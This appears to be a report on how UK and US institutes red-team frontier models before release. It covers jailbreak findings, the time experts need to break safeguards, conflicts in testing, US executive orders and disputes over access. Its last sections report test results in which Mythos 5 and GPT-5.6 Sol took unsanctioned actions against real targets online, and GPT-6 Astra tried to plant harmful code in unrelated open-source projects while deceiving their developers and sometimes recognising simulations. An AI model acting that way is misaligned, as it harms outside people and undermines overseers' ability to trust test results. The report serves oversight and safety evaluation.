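| GPT-5, biological safeguards | UK institute | Up to 7 August 2025 | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every layer | One patch unfinished at release |
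| Both OpenAI systems together | UK institute | May to August 2025 | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Times not given |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Both institutes | Before and after the release of Opus 4 and 4.1 | Five kinds of finding; number not given | One kind patched, one redesign, others improved; times not given |

### Who checked the repairs

The UK institute tested repaired safeguards, since each round began with OpenAI's changes from the previous one. However, there is no published result from either institute on the version that customers received. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it had patched the seven attacks but had not yet given the testers the updated system. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI confirmed the repair of the two security flaws. Anthropic continued to give both institutes its latest safeguards but published no results from retests.

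OpenAI tested its improved monitor against the jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported. This was a sensible way to check whether the fixes worked, but it could not show how the monitor would perform against new attacks, because OpenAI had improved the monitor in response to those same jailbreaks.

OpenAI's published score for the monitor has a similar weakness. The monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have caught in a set of difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The difficulty of the examples lowers the score, but OpenAI knew about the earlier misses and could work on them, which may raise it. OpenAI reprinted the score for GPT-5 without retesting, saying that the monitoring models were the same. Yet the UK institute found an attack that got past those models and GPT-5's own refusals. Patching seven attacks on the previous product had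 not prevented this one, though GPT-5 was a different model and the card does not say when the institute found the attack.

OpenAI also supplied the harmful requests that the institutes used to test ChatGPT agent, because the testers needed to know which answers broke OpenAI's policy. A developer could tune its safeguards to requests it has written itself. Such tuning can only make the safeguards look better than they are, so it does not weaken a finding that the testers broke them, though it would matter if the testers had failed. The testers devised their own methods of attack, which OpenAI had not seen before the institute reported them.

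OpenAI brought in other testers as well, with these results:

| System | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs | Hours not given | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds; OpenAI patched these or judged the content allowed |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI, a research organisation | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
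| GPT-5 | 19 red-teamers with PhDs in biology | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reported jailbreaks, three with specific and usable information, which the monitor would have blocked |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | One possible route past the monitor, with much poorer answers |
| GPT-5 | Users of Gray Swan, a platform for attack competitions | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports; the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples OpenAI reviewed |

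None of these testers got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards while still getting high-quality answers, and OpenAI attributed the remaining two Gray Swan examples to errors in its grading. The UK institute, which had much deeper access, did find a way to do this. New testers are therefore a poor substitute for well-informed ones. The most convincing check would have given new testers the institute's level of access to the final version, but neither company describes such a check.

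Most of what the public knows about the outcome comes from the companies. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute judged that the full system of safeguards became substantially stronger, and that by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The institute did not publish this assessment at the time. In a short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it welcomed the two companies' accounts and referred readers to them. NIST did the same twelve days later. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misrepresented the institute's view, but readers had no separate account to compare it with.

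### How much stronger the safeguards have become

The best published measure of progress is how long an expert at the UK AI Security Institute needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Testers broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

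The government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between generations of models, which is too general because the comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. A member of the institute's red team reported that month that safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often far weaker, even on the same model (Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, also the source of the approximate times below).

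| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First of two unnamed systems, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| Another example, model not named | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |

Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric". One lucky search could change a figure greatly, and the result also depends on the attackers' skill. He said the institute's attackers had become more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress, which would mean the 40-fold figure understates how much the safeguards improved. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts, but criminals are not limited to a few hours of one expert's time.

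The feedback rounds plausibly contributed to the improvement, but the figures do not measure how much. The institute attributes the improvement to additional layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to greater efforts by companies to find and repair universal jailbreaks. More capable models were not much harder to break, and in data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This supports the view that safeguards improve through deliberate work, though it does not separate the effect of the institutes' work from that of the companies' own. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

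The institute does not appear to have published a second edition of the report by late October 2026, so there is no later figure for biological misuse to compare with the first two. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns cyber-attacks. OpenAI reported in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for less protected categories, but it does not establish a trend without an earlier figure for cyber misuse. Citing OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent reports that the institute broke the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch, that OpenAI mitigated the reported attacks, and that the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

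Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how difficult an attack is. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a machine does most of the searching, computing cost and the number of warnings an attack sets off may be better measures.

After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model anyway. It reported that the launch version blocked all the verified severe jailbreaks from its other external tests, but did not claim the same for the institute's attack. This time the institute published its own account of the jailbreak, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber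 evaluation* describes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reported the failed verification, so customers could learn that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the repair.

### Helping a developer and vouching for its model

The two flaws in ChatGPT agent illustrate the case for reporting everything to the developer. If CAISI had withheld them to preserve its test, users would have remained exposed to an attack that could take over their sessions. The US plan had included feedback to the companies since 2024, and the UK institute says its purpose is both to inform governments about risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

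Anthropic also says that lasting collaboration lets outside teams learn a system well enough to uncover complex vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it can yield more than one-off tests before release. The 2025 results support them, since testers found seven universal attacks over four rounds and then another on GPT-5, probably more than a single short test would have found. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out in 2026 that a review after release can still find problems, but it comes too late to change the safeguards before launch.

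The objection is that a tester who has helped to repair a system is badly placed to vouch for it. For the same reason, an auditor is not supposed to prepare the accounts it will later audit. The tester has already used its best attacks, and the developer has built its defences around them. The tester may also want the project to look successful. Both institutes can cite safer products to justify their budgets, and both need the companies' goodwill to get access to the next model.

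There is little evidence that this has made the institutes lenient. The UK institute says publicly that it has broken every system it tested, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to advertise. Its close knowledge of the safeguards probably also makes it a better attacker. The greater risk lies in how others use its involvement. The UK institute has declined to certify models, but Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists both institutes among the "independent organizations" that have tested its models. This is accurate in that neither belongs to Anthropic, but a customer could take it to mean that an independent body had examined the finished product and found it safe. The accounts of the 2025 work contain no such finding.

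The question will matter more if testing becomes official. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the US government lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that CAISI become stronger for this purpose. CAISI might then have to judge safeguards it had helped improve.

An institute could do both jobs with separate teams. One team would work with the developer through as many rounds as time allowed and report every flaw. A second team, with the same access but no part in the repairs, would then attack the release version with methods the developer had not seen, and the institute would publish the result itself. This would cost more, and few people have the necessary skills. The two institutes might be able to share the work, with one helping the developer and the other running the final test, if they did not exchange attacks beforehand.

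The final test would also need a realistic pass mark. If passing meant that no universal jailbreak existed, every system the UK institute has tested would have failed. The mark could instead be a number of expert hours without a successful attack. If testers had a constant chance of success in each hour and needed seven hours on average to break a system, a seven-hour test would fail to break it about 37% of the time, and a 40-hour test about 0.3% of the time. A system that survived 40 hours of testing would almost certainly be harder to break than that one, though an attacker with several hundred hours might still break it.

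If the second team found a serious flaw, it would still have to report it, the developer would have to fix it, and the fix would have to be tested. The conflict between helping a developer and vouching for its safeguards would therefore not fully disappear, but it would become a question of how long the developer is willing to delay a launch. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 while still patching an attack that got past every safeguard, and the published agreements did not require it to wait.

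## The US halt to publication and the order of June 2026

In June 2026 the White House took closer control of US model testing. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate, classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that his officials had told the US institute, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its model reviews; CAISI continued to test models.

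### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump had planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly because several technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the version he later signed as narrower. The signed order allows up to 30 days for reviewing a model. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

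*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on new models, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. They must consult the director of NIST, among other officials, but the order does not mention CAISI.

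A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability reaches a threshold that the order does not give. The process for setting the threshold is classified. Because the definition covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

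Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which might be weeks before the public does. Gizmodo instead describes the period as running up to the wider release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government a model two days before the partners get it would still be within the terms. The order sets aside no time for a feedback round and does not specify what the government should do with its access, so agencies could test the model, use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, or both.

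The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It does not define these rules, and the details presumably belong in the framework. It does not provide for publishing results.

Participation is voluntary, and section 3 expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calls the order "light-touch". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at another firm, think the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

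### Who decides what developers learn

The order tells the agencies to assess models and determine the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The Director of NSA must make that determination after consulting several other officials.

In a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd reads this as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His reading does not fit the wording well, because "such a determination" most naturally refers back to the instruction to "determine the threshold", and the order treats sharing as accompanying the assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the sentence to mean that the director decides whether a model counts as covered. If that is right, "as appropriate" leaves the decision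 about sharing to the agencies that run the process, of which the NSA is only one.

On either reading, the government may withhold an assessment from the company whose model it tested. The order appears to be the first published US document on model testing to allow this in writing. This is probably not a new power, because agencies already had no general duty to share their results. The discretion applies only to the classified process, and the unpublished memoranda still govern CAISI's own tests.

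Classification will restrict sharing anyway, because the engineers who would have to fix a flaw may lack security clearances. A company told only whether its model is covered can do little to tune the model to the test, but it also does not learn what to fix.

### What the halt covered

The instruction to CAISI is not public. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the executive order.

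The Journal connected the pause with growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. This is the most likely motive, but there seems to be no official explanation. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so a dispute over responsibilities may also have contributed.

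CAISI did not stop publishing altogether. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), is 21 pages long.

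Later in July the two institutes published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their report also covered American models, the best of which achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

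The pause therefore seems to have applied mainly to separate reports on American models, though officials may have approved the two July reports as exceptions. In late November the institute's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news. The institute still publishes guidance, and by mid-November NIST had announced its key practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. Press reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research are accurate for most model assessments but not for its work as a whole.

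The June instruction may have had a limited effect on what the public learns about American models, because CAISI seldom published reports on them when it could. The two published evaluations that Budd's letter cites are both of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI does not appear to have published a report on a US model as detailed as the late 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

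The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited press reports that CAISI had stopped including these findings in its reports on Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to explain by 1 September why the government had blocked CAISI's assessment reports and removed its documentation on testing agreements, and to say whether CAISI would test Chinese models for propaganda in future.

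Budd made a milder request, asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He also supported a role for the NSA alongside it. It is unclear whether either man received an answer. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, mentions the questions from Congress but no reply, and reports that the White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the institute.

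### The restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to immediately suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Five senators set out the timeline in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

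Private negotiations followed. On 26 June a defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls completely, 18 days after imposing them. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration.

A test finding apparently did matter in the Anthropic case. According to the senators, the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak finding. The senators do not say who made the finding, what the jailbreak allowed, or whether anyone retested the models before the department restored access. If a single jailbreak were enough to justify a ban, hardly any model could stay on sale, since the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. A narrow flaw may be more serious,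 though, in a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. The senators asked the administration how it distinguishes isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk.

CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence. Chris Fall, its director at the time, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI also played only a minor role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

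The companies did not make CAISI's findings public either. The system cards for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found fewer vulnerabilities or reported them only in private.

The directive to Anthropic came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On a plain reading, the two are legally compatible, because the disclaimer limits only what section 3 of the order authorises and another clause preserves each department's existing powers. OpenAI formally chose its own restriction, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor and may not have felt free to refuse.

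The senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, but complained that companies and customers could not predict its decisions. They argued that developers would delay releases and that buyers abroad would turn to Chinese models, and pointed out that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after 12 June. A single price movement is weak evidence of this, because other news could have caused it.

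The senators also asked whether a company can see and challenge the evidence against its model. They listed advance notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and a route of appeal. These safeguards matter more if the assessment behind a restriction is classified, since a company cannot rebut a finding it has not seen. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It is also unclear whether they received one.

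### The cyber tests of August 2026

On the day of the senators' letter, a White House official said the administration had finalised the voluntary cyber tests that Trump ordered in June. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, wrote that Anthropic had been invited to discuss them at the White House the next day, and that OpenAI and Google reportedly had been too. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, added that the administration completed the framework by its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way.

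The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Those incidents probably made the companies more willing to take part, but it is not known which of them agreed to the final terms. Protect Democracy has sued to obtain records that include the full text of the framework.

| Point | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
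| What the tests measure | How well the most advanced US models can hack | The tasks and the scoring |
| Threshold | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials | The threshold itself |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Which developers agreed, and on what terms |
| Who sees results | Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | What they have shared, and with whom |
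| Testing window | Up to 30 days of access before trusted partners receive a covered model | Any minimum, and any time for a retest |
| Version tested | Developers can submit models still in development | Whether the government must see later versions |
| After a high score | The model counts as covered, and the developer can offer early access | Whether officials then ask for changes or a delay |

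CAISI's part in these tests is uncertain. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. According to its web page, however, the institute is responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations", which suggests that the classified benchmarking is mainly the NSA's job. This makes the halt to publication harder to explain by secrecy, because unclassified work is easier to publish.

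### The institute moves closer to the White House

CAISI had three heads in four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became acting director while keeping his NIST job, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

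On 29 September, Trump signed an order adopting "super intelligence" as the government's term for artificial intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and CAISI became CAISSI. The force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including standards for advanced models, so its report is not due until 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority.

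A change in who supervises the institute may matter more. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays the report, a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the institute.

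If that is correct, Cairncross was already involved in managing CAISI when he helped to stop its reports in June. He is also one of the officials the NSA director must consult about covered models. One person could therefore influence the classified standard, the institute's staff and what the institute publishes.

In November, two former officials described to the Associated Press an arrangement for reporting to a White House office. The arrangement is informal, and outsiders will find it hard to assess because no document needs to specify who may see or change a draft report. No statute defines the institute's duties either, so the administration can reassign its work without asking Congress.

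### The case for secrecy and the fear of muted findings

There are security reasons to keep some results private. A detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help criminals choose a model and a target. Realistic tests may also use unpatched software flaws, and publishing the tasks would reveal them. Even Budd, who wants CAISI's work published, warned that adversaries might steal American technology or disrupt it with malicious prompts and corrupted data. Some people quoted by AP add that placing the institute closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its findings would then also be more likely to influence decisions than they were in June.

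These reasons justify withholding tasks, attack methods and unrepaired flaws, but they are weaker grounds for withholding overall conclusions. In 2024 the two institutes published how often their main attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded without revealing how it worked. In July 2026, shortly before anyone could download Kimi K3, they published a report on what it could do to a weakly defended network. If that was safe, publishing a general conclusion about an American model should be safer, because its developer can still patch or withdraw the model. The leading American models are better at hacking, which might justify more caution, but the same report included their combined score.

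Law may explain better than security why CAISI treats Chinese and American models differently. CAISI can test a publicly available model without an agreement with its developer. When an American developer hands over an unreleased version, trade-secret law limits what CAISI can publish.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this approach overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

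There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding about an American model. The nearest example is the missing results on Chinese censorship, but a wish to protect American companies probably doesn't explain their absence. Political pressure could also work against a company. An administration that removed Burns partly because he had worked for Anthropic might be tempted to exaggerate a flaw in an Anthropic model, or to play down a flaw in a model from a company it favours. The reports now stay inside the government. Publishing their main conclusions would let the developer and outside researchers check for both kinds of distortion.

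### Classified testing and the final test

A classified test can use items that no developer has seen, which is one requirement of a final untouched test. To keep the items unseen, the government would have to run the test away from the developer's servers, but the executive order does not require this.

The order does not provide for a final test of the release version. A developer could submit a checkpoint that falls just below the threshold, train it for another month and release the result without being asked to submit it again. If the model is covered, the government's 30 days may end when the trusted partners receive it. The developer can then change the model in response to their reports before selling it to everyone else, so the government might have assessed a version that is several weeks old.

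A model that exceeds the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. Its developer can offer the government early access and may still release the model. A score below the threshold does not mean that anyone has approved the model.

The classified process is also inadequate as a final safety test because it assesses what a model can do, not whether its safeguards can be bypassed. Concern about a way around safeguards reportedly led to the ban on Mythos and Fable. A model could receive an accurate capability score from the NSA and still go on sale with the same kind of flaw.

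### Proposals to change the order

The most specific proposal to amend the order comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch errors. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. They have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order does not specify.

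Outside assessors could catch technical mistakes in a classified benchmark, but the extra step would take time, and 30 days is already short. They would help less against political pressure, because these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The published criteria would determine who gets a model early but would not show how it performed.

The five senators want Congress to replace case-by-case decisions with a public framework in law. Two bills that Transformer described in July would strengthen the institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a statutory basis and a budget of up to $20 million, and would commission a study on moving it out of NIST. The act would make it harder for an administration to sideline the institute, but would leave its work much the same. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have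 the institute oversee a system of licensed auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire an auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations.

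## Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: two releases of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. The UK institute tested Astra before its release but did not receive Mythos 5.1. Neither company broke a published agreement, because their memoranda with the British government contain no clause on access to models.

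### Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the UK institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic did give access to similar American bodies, according to ITPro, but the article does not name them.

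A British test of Mythos 5.1 would have been especially useful because it could have shown whether Anthropic had corrected behaviour seen in its predecessor, Mythos 5, during one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute was running without the filters that block cyber misuse.

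In September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, about the institute's lack of access to the model. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, so it had not singled out the institute. He also wrote that the institute had "long-standing arrangements" to test models from major developers. This fits the evidence that unpublished access agreements exist, but any such agreements did not get the institute access to this model.

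De Zoete cited the test of Astra as evidence that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. According to Mint, he said the institute's relationships allow it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The wording is careful, since "a range" need not include every important model or every company.

Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. British officials quoted in the Financial Times suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

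### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly helped stop the US institute's reports on models in June. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

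A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request "because they're American companies" and called it existing policy for every new frontier model. The UK institute's early access to Astra fits this policy only if American testers had the model first. A personal blog post, *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), places the US government among Astra's first testers, but it is weak evidence.

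It is also uncertain whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. It did so more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the date of the request is not public. Stan writes that Anthropic appears to have complied, but the company also had its own reason to be cautious, because in June the Commerce Department had made it cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5.

ITPro interpreted the request as also covering Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three came out on 22 September, two days before the story, so any later permission would have come too late for Britain to test them before release.

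The British government avoided public criticism. It said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Officials played down the likely effect, according to Business Standard.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

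Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, partly confirmed this the next day. He said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

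Argon is an odd example because the request reported by Politico concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and testing a Google model does not show that either has resumed sharing. By 26 October the AI Security Institute had posted no evaluation of Argon or Mythos 5.1 on its blog, and there appears to be no public record that it received Mythos 5.1.

### Access that others can withdraw

Either a company or its home government can withdraw voluntary access, and outsiders still cannot tell which of them made the decision for Mythos 5.1. Most accounts call the American policy a request, but NDTV Profit describes a policy that "required White House approval", so its strength is also unclear. The difference between a request and a requirement may matter little to a company that has already had its models shut down by export controls.

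When a reporter asked Narayan how long the restored access would last, he said a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation.

There is a reasonable case for letting American testers go first. If a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, US agencies will want to check their own networks for those flaws before more people can use the model. The UK institute's incident also shows that testing such a model can put outsiders at risk, though no American official appears to have given this as a reason.

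The two countries' tests are easier to fit in before a launch if they run at the same time. The executive order of June 2026 allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. If British testers can start only when the Americans have finished, the developer has to delay its launch or give the British little or no time. The two institutes could avoid much of this problem by testing jointly, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, if both governments agreed.

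A British law giving the institute a right to test models would help only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. If the US government went further and banned sharing, a company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market.

Excluding the UK institute also limits what the public learns. The US institute has published little about American models since June, so the UK institute has become the main government source of findings on them. Without its findings, customers have to rely on the developer and the private firms the developer chooses.

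An institute that can lose access at any time might also avoid embarrassing the companies it depends on. The Astra case is evidence against this worry. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, the institute published unflattering findings about the model, even though its access to OpenAI's future models was in doubt.

### What the UK institute found in GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The British findings in the card cover whether Astra stays within its instructions and whether people could monitor its reasoning. For an outside view of its hacking ability, OpenAI relied instead on Irregular, a private security company.

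In its main test, the institute examined whether Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. The model received a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models playing the part of the outside world. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on.

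In some runs, Astra tried to get harmful code into open-source projects unrelated to the exercise and deceived their developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

The AI Security Institute concluded in a post on 28 September that Astra carries out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web, citing the post, reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It is unclear why Astra's rate is so much higher than the 12% in the system card. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from a revised test.

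| Test by the UK institute | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attacks, instructions silent on internet access (system card) | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | Not given |
| Supply-chain attacks, internet access more explicitly ruled out (system card) | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | Not given |
| Supply-chain attacks, cyber classifiers off (the September post, according to The Next Web) | 29.2% | 6.3% |
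| Following an instruction about how to word its private reasoning | 93% | 48% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. The institute did not know how much the possibility of a simulation influenced the model, but it pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

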